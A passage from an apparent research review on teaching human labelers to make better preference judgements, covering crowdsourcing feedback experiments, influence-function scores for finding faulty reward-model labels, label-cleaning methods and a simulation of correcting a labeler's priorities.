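The improvement was largest on the photographs with the most faces. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that the running score made the effect of a few poor annotations clearer, which encouraged workers to pay attention on the harder images. People already know what a face looks like, so finding every face in a crowd probably takes patience more than instruction. In the earlier example, finding the missed face would raise the worker's score from 74 to 82 even if they drew boxes no better. Motivation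 and departures could therefore account for most, and perhaps all, of the 7.5%.

Researchers could test whether seeing the right answers makes labelers more accurate by giving two groups the same gold items, warnings, bonuses and running score, but showing the reference boxes to only one group.

### How the mix of answers can mislead

Labelers may also draw the wrong lesson from correct answers. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) asked workers to label an online retailer's product search results as "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". An iPhone case, for example, is "Not Matching" for the search "iphone".

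Workers first had to complete 20 training items, and then got five more for every 20 results they judged. After each mistake, they saw the right answer and why it was right. Workers with low accuracy were warned and then blocked.

Five groups of workers received the same instructions and pay but a different mix of training answers. "Not Matching" was the right answer for 8% to 84% of the training items, depending on the group, and for 83% of the test items. Average accuracy rose from 69% to 79% as the training mix got closer to the test mix. However, a worker who always answered "Not Matching" would have scored 83%, more than the average worker in any group, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the training succeeded.

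Based on estimates from the reported averages, workers whose training items were 84% "Not Matching" recognised 83% of the true "Not Matching" results, compared with 77% for workers whose training items were about half "Not Matching". But they also wrongly applied the label to about 37% of the other results, compared with about 28%. They seem to have learned partly how common the label was, which improves scores on a test where most results are "Not Matching" but doesn't make workers better at telling the results apart.

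Majority votes were most accurate after the evenly split training, at 87.7%, compared with 85% when the training mix matched the test mix. A likely reason is that workers who expect the same answer make the same mistakes, which voting can't remove. Of the 149 people who did the training, 33 failed it and never reached the test items. Each group had only 17 to 37 workers who passed, so the ranking might change if the experiment were repeated. No group went without training, so the experiment cannot show whether training helped.

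The same thing could happen with preference labels. If a project tries to correct labelers' bias toward long answers by using gold pairs in which the shorter response is nearly always better, labelers may just learn to choose the shorter one. Including pairs in which the longer response is better would make that shortcut fail.

### Studying a mistake or studying an example

*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) found that somebody else's worked example was more useful to workers than feedback on their own answers, even though feedback addresses the mistakes a person really makes. Mechanical Turk workers were given difficult questions that usually took several web searches to answer. They did two training tasks, or none, and then up to five test questions.

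| Training | Accuracy per test question | Share who finished everything | Payment for training, per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0.00 |
| Answering two questions, with no answers shown | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Answering two questions, then seeing the answer and an expert's solution | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Reading an expert's solution to the two questions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

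Reading expert solutions raised accuracy by 13 points and had the lowest cost of any training. People dropping out probably doesn't explain the gain, because almost the same share finished with this training as with none. Extra effort may have contributed, since workers who had read the solutions spent 9.6 minutes on each test question, while untrained workers spent 8.3. The trained workers may have learned from the solutions how thorough to be as well as how to search.

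The workers who practised without seeing any answers are a good comparison group for testing feedback, because they attempted the same two questions as the workers who then saw the solutions. They scored 54%, while the workers who received feedback scored 51%. The gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the right answers helped more than practice alone.

Doroudi and colleagues looked at the mistakes to find out why. Four of the five test questions had a tempting wrong answer that was a step on the way to the right one. Workers who had seen corrections were the least likely to give that answer. On question A, such answers made up 31% of their errors, compared with 61% for untrained workers, and their accuracy of 84% was the highest of any group. On question B, which had no such answer, workers who had seen corrections scored 26%, while untrained workers scored 43%.

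The authors suggest that people compared the solution with their own answer, noticed what they had got wrong and skipped the rest, as students often do with returned homework. They connect this with a psychological theory that feedback changes behaviour only where it draws attention. They also speculate that workers who got the training questions right felt they were doing well enough and put in less effort. On Question B, which asked for the three-word name of a freeway, these workers may have settled for the first plausible name they found.

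The design also favoured the examples somewhat. Workers had to spend at least 30 seconds on each example, and earned $0.10 for reading it. Workers who instead saw the expert's solution after answering a question could skip it, and earned nothing for reading it. Asking these workers how the expert's approach differed from their own might have made the feedback more useful, as Doroudi and colleagues propose.

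Seeing the right answer may matter little for this kind of task. Among the workers who checked other people's solutions, those who had checked longer ones tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.46), and whether the solutions were correct made no clear difference. In a second experiment, checking a short solution and then a long one worked about as well as reading two expert examples. Workers seem to have learned from these solutions how to search thoroughly, even when the answers were wrong.

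### Judging one's own work

Workers may not need someone else to point out their mistakes. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to write reviews of six products they owned. The task was writing rather than labelling, but the study directly compares self-assessment with expert assessment. Some workers judged each of their reviews against a checklist, some received an expert's assessment based on the same checklist, and some had no assessment.

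An expert rated the reviews on a nine-point scale without knowing which group each came from. Reviews averaged 6.35 with self-assessment, 6.01 with the expert's assessment and 5.69 with neither. Both assessed groups did significantly better than the group without assessment, but did not differ significantly from each other. Self-assessment helped even though people rated their own reviews an average of 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

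Some of the improvement may be due to which workers stayed. The dropout rate was 78% among workers assigned to self-assessment, 61% among those assigned to expert assessment and 47% among those assigned to neither. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that weak writers may have left once they realised they would have to assess their work or have it assessed. Ratings by other crowd workers did not differ significantly between the groups.

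Changes over the series of reviews are better evidence of learning, because the analysis accounted for differences between workers. Ratings rose by about 0.25 points per review when workers assessed their own work and by 0.10 when the expert assessed it, though the second increase is less certain. Ratings stayed flat when there was neither kind of assessment. But the analysis included only 20 workers who assessed their own work, and it covered at most six reviews from each.

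### Judging machine-written text

The evidence on machine-written text is more limited and less encouraging. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) showed people a harmful request and a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. Participants then predicted whether the model's final answer would be safe, usually a refusal, or unsafe.

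The participants were seven computer science graduate students who all worked with language models. One group could study 100 examples that showed how the model later answered, while the other received only instructions. Both groups then judged the same 60 new cases.

The trained group was right 76% of the time and the untrained group 78%. With so few people, a two-point difference means little. But the trained participants agreed less with each other, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.29 against 0.50. In interviews afterwards, participants said they relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning or words like "illegal", which had no consistent connection with what the model did next. Perhaps the examples led participants to infer different false patterns.

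Even the 78% may not reflect much skill. Up to 75% of the answers in the study's datasets were unsafe, so a person who always predicted "unsafe" might have done nearly as well.

This was only a partial test of feedback to labelers, because participants studied other cases without ever seeing corrections of their own predictions, and the reference labels came from automated evaluators rather than human experts. Some participants also made little use of the examples. One said they seemed "intuitive enough" and did not go back to them, while another spent over an hour on them without finding a consistent strategy. A third estimated that studying all 100 properly would take at least 12 hours.

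The examples contained something to learn, but probably not in a form people could see. Chan and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the model's internal activations for the same 100 cases, instead of on the text, and the classifier outperformed both groups. GPT-4.1, which read the text as the participants did, also did worse than the classifier, even with the 100 examples in its prompt.

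### What makes an item teachable?

These experiments suggest that feedback is most likely to work when the labeler can see what was wrong, the same rule applies to later items, and the correction comes promptly. The car advice in Anthropic's data is a good candidate for feedback because the mistake is obvious once someone points it out, and checking whether an answer solves the user's actual problem is useful on almost any pair.

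This explanation fits the chain-of-thought test, in which people had no reliable cue, found no stable rule and received no correction. Because all three were missing, we can't tell from this result which one mattered. The explanation also fits half of the web-search results. Workers who had seen corrections were less likely to stop searching too early, which is a visible mistake that can occur on many questions. The corrections did not help them find the right sequence of searches, which is different for every question.

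The explanation does not account for the drop on question B. The authors guess that being told an answer was correct made some people careless. If so, a project that shows labelers their successes as well as their mistakes should check that accuracy does not fall on unrelated items.

Drawing boxes around faces meets all three conditions, but regular visible gold added only 1.8 points. The workers had already qualified and seen examples, so they may have had little left to learn. To help, feedback has to clearly teach labelers something they don't already know. The rule they learn also has to hold outside the gold items. In the search-relevance experiment, "The answer is usually 'Not Matching'" was easy to learn and worked well in some training sets, but it would fail on a batch with a different mix of answers.

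Of the three conditions, immediate correction has the weakest support. People improved after reading expert solutions and after assessing their own work, without anyone correcting them. None of the experiments here compared giving labelers the same correction immediately and after a delay. The evidence for explanations has a similar gap. Le and colleagues, Hettiachchi and colleagues, and Doroudi and colleagues all gave labelers more than a mark, and none had a comparison group that received only the mark.

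Teaching labelers to spot a false claim in a confident response would be harder than teaching them the car example. The wording may not reveal the error, and a correction about one drug or date will not help with the next. Feedback might still teach labelers to look claims up, but that takes time, and labelers who earn a fixed amount per item lose money by doing it. A project would probably have to pay for the checking as well as recommend it.

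## How can a reward model show which labels conflict with expert judgement?

Min and colleagues tested a method that uses a reward model to estimate which of a labeler's choices conflict with the experts' choices, even on comparisons no expert has seen. The method needs expert labels only on a small, separate set of comparisons. With gold items, a project can correct a labeler only on comparisons that an expert has also judged.

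### From an expert set to a ranked list

The method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the labelers' preference labels.
2. Compute the model's loss on the expert set, which it has not trained on.
3. Estimate how that loss would change if each training label counted slightly more.
4. Rank the labels by this estimate, starting with the most harmful.

The direct way to do step 3 is to retrain the model without a given label and measure the loss again. With 15,000 labels, that means 15,000 training runs. An influence function, a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s, replaces the retraining with a formula:

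$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $d$ is one training label, together with its prompt and two responses, and $\ell(d)$ is its Bradley-Terry loss. The gradient $\nabla \ell(d)$ gives the rate at which that loss changes with each of the model's weights. $L_{\text{val}}$ is the total loss on the expert set. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the result is a single number.

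The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Counting label $d$ more heavily would push the weights toward lowering its loss. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives how far the weights would move before the other labels' losses balanced that push. Multiplying by the expert-set gradient then gives the effect of this movement on the expert-set loss. The score is positive if the label raises the expert-set loss and negative if it lowers it.

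### A worked example with one weight

Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, using a single weight $w$. Let $x$ be +1 when the labeler chose the longer answer and −1 when they chose the shorter one, so that the chosen answer's score minus the other's is $wx$. If the labels are evenly split between longer and shorter answers, the best-fitting weight is 0, and the model gives each answer an equal chance of being chosen.

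At that point, the gradient of a label's loss is $-x/2$, which is −1/2 for a "longer" label and +1/2 for a "shorter" one. The second derivative is $\sigma(0)(1-\sigma(0)) = 1/4$ for every label, so $H$ is 1/4 and its inverse is 4. If the expert set has one item, and the expert chose the shorter answer, the expert-set gradient is +1/2. The scores are then:

$$I(\text{longer}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = +1, \qquad I(\text{shorter}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$$

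This model is small enough that we can check the scores by retraining it. With 100 labels, a score of +1 predicts that removing the label lowers the expert-set loss by about 1/100. Retraining on the other 99 labels lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.683, as predicted.

Every "longer" label gets the same score of +1, even where the longer answer was better. The score measures a label's effect on the expert-set loss, not whether the label is right. A real reward model has millions of weights and can distinguish a long, accurate answer from a long, empty one, but its training limits how well it can do so.

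The scores in this example also add up to zero, as they do whenever a model fits its training data as well as it can, because the gradients of the training labels then cancel out. Some labels would therefore have positive scores even if a perfect labeler had produced all of them, so zero is not a natural cut-off when a project chooses which labels to treat as suspect.

### Why the method needs two approximations

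Min and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a smaller number of added ones, in this case 42 million. The Hessian has a row and a column for each added weight, so storing it would take about 7 petabytes (7 million gigabytes), and inverting it is infeasible.

They therefore used DataInf, an existing approximation of the inverse:

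$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{d}\left(\mathrm{Id} - \frac{v_d v_d^{\top}}{\lambda + v_d^{\top}v_d}\right)$$

In this formula, $v_d$ is the gradient of label $d$, $n$ is the number of labels, $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the calculation stable, and $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. DataInf treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one per label. Because inverting that average is hard, DataInf inverts each simple matrix exactly and averages the inverses. The result differs from the true inverse, just as the average of the inverses of 2 and 4 is 0.375 while the inverse of their average is 0.33. But the calculation needs only dot products, which multiply two gradients number by number and add up the results.

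DataInf's worst-case error grows with the square of the number of weights in each layer. The actual error is unknown because nobody can compute the exact scores for a model of this size, so Min and colleagues judged the approximation by how well it worked in practice.

The other obstacle is storage, since one gradient takes up 160 MB and the gradients for 100,000 labels would fill 15.6 TB. Min and colleagues compress each gradient to 256 KB by shuffling its 42 million numbers, multiplying each by +1 or −1 at random, dividing them into 65,536 bins and adding up each bin. They use the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. The dot product of two compressed gradients then equals the dot product of the originals plus many products of mismatched numbers, which cancel on average because the signs are random.

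Compression reduced the storage to 24.4 GB and had almost no effect on how well the scores detected errors. For 100,000 labels, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. A project could also reuse the compressed gradients with a different expert set, since the training gradients do not depend on the expert set.

### Finding planted errors

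To test the scores, Min and colleagues planted errors in a set of 15,000 comparisons from the public Anthropic-HH dataset. In one version, they took a fifth of the comparisons and switched the label wherever the shorter response had won, which changed 6.56% of all labels. In another, they switched 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response, meaning the one that flattered or agreed with the user more. Two AI models had rated the responses for sycophancy.

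The validation sets contained the opposite preference. The "Concise" set had 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter response won, and the "Less Sycophantic" set had 171 in which the less flattering response won. The researchers filtered both sets from ordinary Anthropic-HH labels, with no expert labeling, so the experiment tests whether the scores can reveal a known bias rather than whether they can recover expert judgement.

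The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered label. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the responses | 0.589 | 0.533 |
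| Distance from the validation set (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest validation items | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence scores also detected labeling errors better than GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, which picked the more helpful response in each pair. At the same false-alarm rate as GPT-4o, the scores detected 5.3% more of the length errors and 14.8% more of the sycophancy errors. Both models date from 2024, and a current model might well do better.

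The length test lacks a useful comparison with a rule that flags every label favouring the longer response. This rule would catch all the planted errors, because they all favour the longer response. Based on how often the shorter response won in the original data, its AUC would be between 0.64 and 0.68. The influence scores clearly do more than detect length, but they beat this rule by less than they beat the detectors in the table.

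An AUC of 0.8 still leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 80% of the planted length errors, a project would have to flag about 790 planted errors and 4,700 unaltered labels, so only one flagged label in seven would be a planted error. For sycophancy, the proportion would be about one in sixteen. Some of the unaltered labels were probably already wrong, which makes these figures somewhat too pessimistic.

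The retraining result is less convincing than the detection result. When Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest scores, the reward model became more accurate on the Concise set, but its accuracy on comparisons where the longer response had won fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Accuracy across both sets, weighted by size, was 47% before the correction and 49% after it. A model trained on the original labels also got 49%. An accuracy of 49% is no better than guessing, which is strange for a reward model tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, so the gain from retraining needs to be replicated independently.

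### Checking labels that nobody had altered

Giving feedback requires finding real mistakes. Min and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on the original labels and took the 100 labels with the highest scores, including the one in the car example. Their four reviewers compared the responses in these 100 pairs and in 100 random pairs without seeing the original labels.

| Labels checked | Judged wrong | Judged correct | Tie |
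|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The scores are a good way to decide which labels an expert should check. To find 47 mistakes, an expert would have to read 100 comparisons chosen using the scores, or about 360 chosen at random, going by the rate in the first random sample. The difference is smaller for sycophancy, where the expert would find 55 mistakes in about 170 random comparisons.

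But the list is not ready to show to labelers. If a project presented all 100 length labels as errors, 38 of its corrections would be wrong and another 15 would concern pairs with no clear winner. A labeler who accepted every correction would fix 47 labels but make 38 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only nine. The labeler might also start doubting sound judgements, or notice the wrong corrections and stop trusting the rest.

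It would be safer to have an expert confirm the mistakes first. Even then, labelers will probably have chosen the longer response in most of them, so the project would have to mix in pairs where the longer response is better, as with gold items.

A label's score doesn't show the labeler what was wrong, but splitting the score into parts could partly fix this. The expert-set loss is a sum over expert items, so the score is also a sum, with one part for each item. A project could find the item that contributes most to a high score and show it to the labeler as an example of how the expert judged a similar choice. It's uncertain whether the labeler would find the example relevant, given what other researchers have found about influence scores for single items.

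### How much depends on the expert set

The expert set can be small. Min and colleagues found that detection of length errors stopped improving at about 50 validation pairs, and detection of sycophancy at about 100. An expert could judge that many pairs in a day or two.

The set's contents matter more than its size. When the researchers used comparisons in which the longer response had won, the AUC for length errors fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing. Reversing that ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as with the Concise set. The two sets thus produced nearly opposite rankings of which labels were most suspect. This matches the one-weight example, where an expert item favouring the longer answer would reverse every sign.

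The combined set worked less well than the Concise set, though still better than guessing. The weaker result matters because real experts would sometimes prefer the longer response and sometimes the shorter one. To build a set as focused as the Concise set, researchers have to know in advance which bias they are looking for. The validation labels came from a designated expert only in the paper's simulation of two invented labelers, Alice and Bob.

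The expert set also has to resemble the items the labelers judge. With 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, as the expert set, the AUC for length errors was 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and range from "c#" to instructions with many steps, whereas Anthropic-HH mostly has simple questions. A newer model also wrote HelpSteer2's responses. A project therefore can't rely on a public set of expert judgements and will probably have to pay experts to label some of its own items.

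### Doubts about influence estimates

The formula assumes that the model has reached a minimum of its training loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from that minimum. The one-weight example satisfies both conditions, but large neural networks usually don't. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were unreliable for many deep networks, partly because common approximations of the inverse Hessian had large errors. A reply, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), accepted the theoretical reasons for concern but argued that the estimates are so hard to test that their fragility "remains unclear".

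Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested DataInf in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They trained Llama2-7b on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, gave it harmful requests, and checked whether the training example DataInf rated most influential on each response was harmful. It was 92.5% of the time when half the training examples were harmful, 52.5% when a quarter were, and 7.3% when 8% were, which is no better than picking at random. In one case, DataInf rated an example about recycling paper as the most influential on a response about insider trading.

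A simpler method did much better. It compared the model's internal activations for the response with those for each training example, and it was right at least 97.5% of the time on the same mixtures. Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions fail. First, the approximate inverse Hessian is often close to a plain rescaling, so it adds little. Second, it is hard to tell when a model has finished training. Third, changes in a model's weights may not reflect changes in its behaviour. Harmful and harmless training moved the weights by about the same distance, but the model complied with 91% of harmful requests after the harmful training and 0.5% after the harmless training. The influence formula also accounts for the direction in which the weights move, which weakens this third argument.

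These results are worrying for labelling, where mistakes may also make up only a few per cent of the data. But Min and colleagues got useful scores with 6.56% planted errors, and their two activation-based detectors did poorly. This is probably because harmful examples share a subject, which shows up in the activations, whereas a wrong preference label can concern any subject and differs from a correct one only in which response won. Min and colleagues also summed the effects on many validation items, which may average out some of the noise in single estimates. If so, the overall ranking of labels would be more trustworthy than any single expert item chosen to explain a score.

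A preference label might also get a high influence score because it shares some feature with the experts' rejected responses, without being a mistake. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern, so they could be fairly sure which sentences the full model had learned it from. The sentences that three influence methods (not including DataInf) scored highly were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. These models learned to predict text rather than to score responses, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

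It is also open to question what these methods should estimate. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers usually justify them by how well their estimates match the results of retraining, for example without one of the training examples. But according to Sindlinger and colleagues, the effect of removing one example depends heavily on the randomness of training, and can miss effects that examples have only as a group. Missing group effects is a problem for finding systematic bias. If a thousand labels favour long answers, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing all of them could change the reward model a great deal.

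*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single kind of attribution method may give an incomplete picture. A project could check its list of flagged labels by retraining the reward model twice, once without those labels and once without the same number of randomly chosen ones, and comparing the two models' losses on expert items that it didn't use to compute the scores.

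### Other ways to find faulty labels

Most alternatives do not need an expert set. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, none of them based on influence functions. One of the most consistent methods used six public reward models and removed any comparison in which most of them scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. A language model trained on the cleaned Anthropic-HH data scored an average of 7.29 on a separate reward model, compared with 6.00 for one trained on the original data.

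Removing suspect labels generally worked better than reversing them. On HelpSteer2, removal raised the average score from 6.51 to 6.83, but reversal lowered it to 5.46. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the flagged comparisons and found that some were labeled correctly and many others had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Telling a labeler that they chose the wrong response would be pointless when the fault is in the prompt.

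A committee of reward models costs little to run, but its votes can differ from experts' judgements. If all the models learned to score long answers higher, they would fail to flag the labels that a project wants to correct. Yeh and Li had no verified labels to compare with, so they could not measure how many of the flagged labels were wrong.

Estimates of the number of faulty labels vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic-HH are faulty, more than Min and colleagues' reviewers found in either random sample. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets, and recommends dropping such pairs. Many pairs are nearly tied, so the count depends on how a method treats them.

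Other methods deal with doubtful labels during training. *RE-PO* (2025) gives each label a confidence and reduces the effect of those with low confidence. In one case, the prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The chosen response started with the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and answers, and *RE-PO* gave the label a confidence of only about 0.04. An expert could easily explain this mistake to a labeler, and the lesson about following instructions would apply to many other items.

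A method that does well on random errors may still miss a bias that labelers share. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which corrects labels during training, was tested by swapping up to 30% of pairs at random, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls random swapping a standard protocol. Min and colleagues instead planted errors that were all biased in the same direction.

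Two recent methods also start from a small set of trusted examples. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapts a gradient method to preference pairs, using 150 validation pairs in which the harmful response is deliberately labelled as better. Training pairs with similar gradients are the likely sources of harmful behaviour. A project could do the same with examples of a labeler's known bias.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few clean labels to estimate how likely each item's label is to be wrong, then adjusts the training loss accordingly. The method works with ratings of single responses, such as likes, rather than comparisons. The error rate varies by item because some judgements are clearer than others. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and a response moves it to 2 PM, so nearly everyone should reject that response. In another,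 one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and people can reasonably disagree about which is better. A labeler who chose the 2 PM response needs a correction, but one who preferred sympathy may only need to know which quality matters more for the project.

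## Can a labeler be taught an expert's priorities?

An expert and a labeler may see the same strengths and weaknesses in two responses but choose differently because they have different priorities. Correcting such a labeler one comparison at a time could be slow, and telling them which qualities count most may work better. Min and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback with two invented labelers, an expert named Alice and a non-expert named Bob.

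### Two labelers with different weights

Every response in the simulation has four scores from HelpSteer2, whose human annotators judged correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. A labeling strategy is a set of four weights, one for each score. The simulated labeler multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and chooses the response with the higher total.

The following example uses Alice's weights, one of Bob's five sets of weights, and two made-up responses.

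| | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's weights | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Bob's weights | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Shorter response | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Longer response | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

For the shorter response, Alice's total is

$$1.04 \times 4 + 0.46 \times 4 + 0.47 \times 2 - 0.33 \times 2 = 6.28$$

Alice's total for the longer response is 5.05, so she chooses the shorter one. Bob's totals are 8.4 for the shorter response and 11.3 for the longer one, so he chooses the longer one. They agree that the longer response is less correct and more verbose, but Alice takes points off for verbosity, while Bob gives verbosity more than five times as much weight as correctness.

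Alice's weights are the ones that HelpSteer2's developers used to do well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rather than weights modelled on a human expert. Min and colleagues picked Bob's five sets of weights at random, keeping only sets that matched Alice's preferences on 70–80% of the pairs and discarding any that were too similar. In all five, verbosity has 2.4 to 5.5 times the weight of correctness. The simulation therefore tests only variations of one mistaken priority, a liking for long answers.

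### From influence scores to new weights

Bob labels 8,218 pairs of responses and Alice labels 432. Bob doesn't know Alice's weights or the four quality scores of the responses she judged. The researchers train a reward model on Bob's labels and compute an influence score for each label, using Alice's pairs as the expert set. They split Bob's labels at the median score, treating the higher-scoring half as harmful and the other half as helpful.

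This split mislabels many of Bob's choices. He disagrees with Alice on only about 27% of the pairs, or roughly 2,220, but the harmful half contains 4,109 labels, so at least 1,880 of those (46%) must match what Alice would have chosen.

The next step can tolerate many such errors because it looks for a pattern across all the labels. For each pair, the researchers subtract the scores of the response Bob rejected from the scores of the one he chose. In the example, this gives (−1, 0, 1, 2), because his choice was one point less correct, one point more complex and two points more verbose. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, then finds a set of weights so that the weighted differences add up to high totals in the helpful half and low totals in the harmful half. If Bob's harmful choices tend to be the more verbose responses, verbosity gets a lower weight.

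These weights replace Bob's old ones. Label accuracy, the share of the 8,218 pairs on which Bob and Alice agree, rose by 15.8%. If that means percentage points, accuracy rose from about 73% to 89%, and more than half of Bob's disagreements with Alice disappeared. Splitting the labels by their distance from Alice's pairs in the reward model's internal activations, instead of by influence, made Bob's labels worse. Influence scores worked reasonably well with only 50 of Alice's labels.

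Min and colleagues also measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two sets of weights and ignores their size. It is 1 if the priorities are identical and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. Bob's five original sets had an average similarity of 0.36 to Alice's, and the average rose by 0.45, so it must have ended at about 0.81. Bob's priorities therefore still differed noticeably from Alice's, even though the two agreed on nearly nine pairs out of ten. Labelers with different weights often agree because good qualities tend to occur together. When one response is both more correct and more coherent than the other, labelers will usually prefer it whichever quality they weight more.

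The researchers tested Bob on the same 8,218 pairs they had used for the update. He would probably do almost as well on new pairs from the same dataset, because he could not memorise that many pairs with only four weights.

### Why did the reward model gain so little?

The reward model trained on Bob's labels became only 2.2% more accurate. This gain matters more to a developer than the gain in label accuracy. Min and colleagues don't explain why the two gains differ, but there are several possible reasons.

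Bob's labels are computed directly from the four quality scores, while the reward model has only the text. To benefit from better labels, it has to learn to tell from the text which response is more correct, and 8,218 examples may not be enough for that. Even a reward model trained on Alice's own labels might not match her choices much more often. The paper does not test such a model, so we don't know how much improvement was possible.

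The corrected labels may also be unusually hard to learn from, because Alice and Bob disagree only when the responses have different strengths, for example when one is more correct and the other more complex. When one response is better in nearly every way, Bob's original labels were already right, so a reward model could learn from those pairs before the update.

Chance may have affected the result too. The gain of 2.2 percentage points is nine or ten of the 432 test pairs, and a single accuracy figure of around 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging over five versions of Bob reduces that error less than five separate tests would, because all five share Alice's pairs. The true gain could be twice as large or close to zero.

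### What the simulation leaves out

No person received feedback in this experiment. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an expert and a non-expert might score the same quality differently, and that real labelers would probably look at only a few of the most and least influential labels. They recommend experiments with people.

The assumption that Alice and Bob perceive each quality identically rules out mistakes like the one in the car example, where the labeler preferred advice about a jump-start to a roadside assistance number. Suppose an expert gives the jump-start advice scores of 0 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 4 for verbosity, and gives the roadside number 3, 3, 1 and 1. With Alice's weights, the roadside number wins by 4.64 to 1.46. But a labeler with the same weights who believed the jump-start advice was fully correct, and gave it a 4 for correctness, would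 wrongly prefer it by 5.62 to 4.64.

Bob also adopts the new weights completely, while a person might change their habits only partly. If Bob moved halfway from his old weights to Alice's, he would still prefer the longer response in the first example, by 8.18 to 7.34. His choice would change only after he moved about 70% of the way. So real feedback could shift a labeler's priorities a lot without changing many labels.

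The weighted sum simplifies how experts judge. With Alice's weights, a response that scores 0 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 3 for complexity and 1 for verbosity gets 2.92 points, while one that scores 2, 2, 1 and 2 gets 2.81. Few experts would choose a fluent answer that is entirely wrong over a clumsy one that is partly right, but no fixed weights can express a rule like "coherence counts only if the answer is mostly correct". Min and colleagues suggest that future work try more flexible strategies.

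### What judgement psychology adds

Psychologists have long described people's judgements using weights. In the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, a person can't observe something directly and has to infer it from cues, as a doctor might infer how ill a patient is from temperature, pulse and colour. Researchers ask the person to judge many cases, then use regression to estimate how much weight each cue has in those judgements. They also estimate the weights that best predict the right answers. A standard formula connects the two:

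$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

$r_a$ is the correlation between the person's judgements and the right answers. $G$ is the correlation between the totals from the person's weights and the totals from the best weights. $R_e$ measures how well the best weights predict the right answers, and $R_s$ measures how consistently the person follows their own weights. The last term covers agreement that the weights don't capture, and it is zero if $C$ is zero.

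Alice and Bob follow their weights without error, so the equivalents of $R_e$ and $R_s$ are both 1, and only the match between their priorities matters. Real labelers are less consistent. Suppose the last term is zero, $R_e$ is 0.9, $R_s$ is 0.7 and $G$ is 0.6. The labeler's judgements then have a correlation of 0.38 with the expert's. Teaching the labeler the expert's exact priorities would raise $G$ to 1 and the correlation to 0.63. The correlation could not rise further unless the labeler became more consistent. Teaching priorities would not fix the kind of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

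The lens model also suggests several things a project could tell a labeler. Outcome feedback gives the right answer to a particular case, as a visible gold item does. Cognitive feedback describes how the cues relate to the right answers or to the person's judgements. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, describe a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor that divided cognitive feedback into three parts. For Bob, they might look like this:

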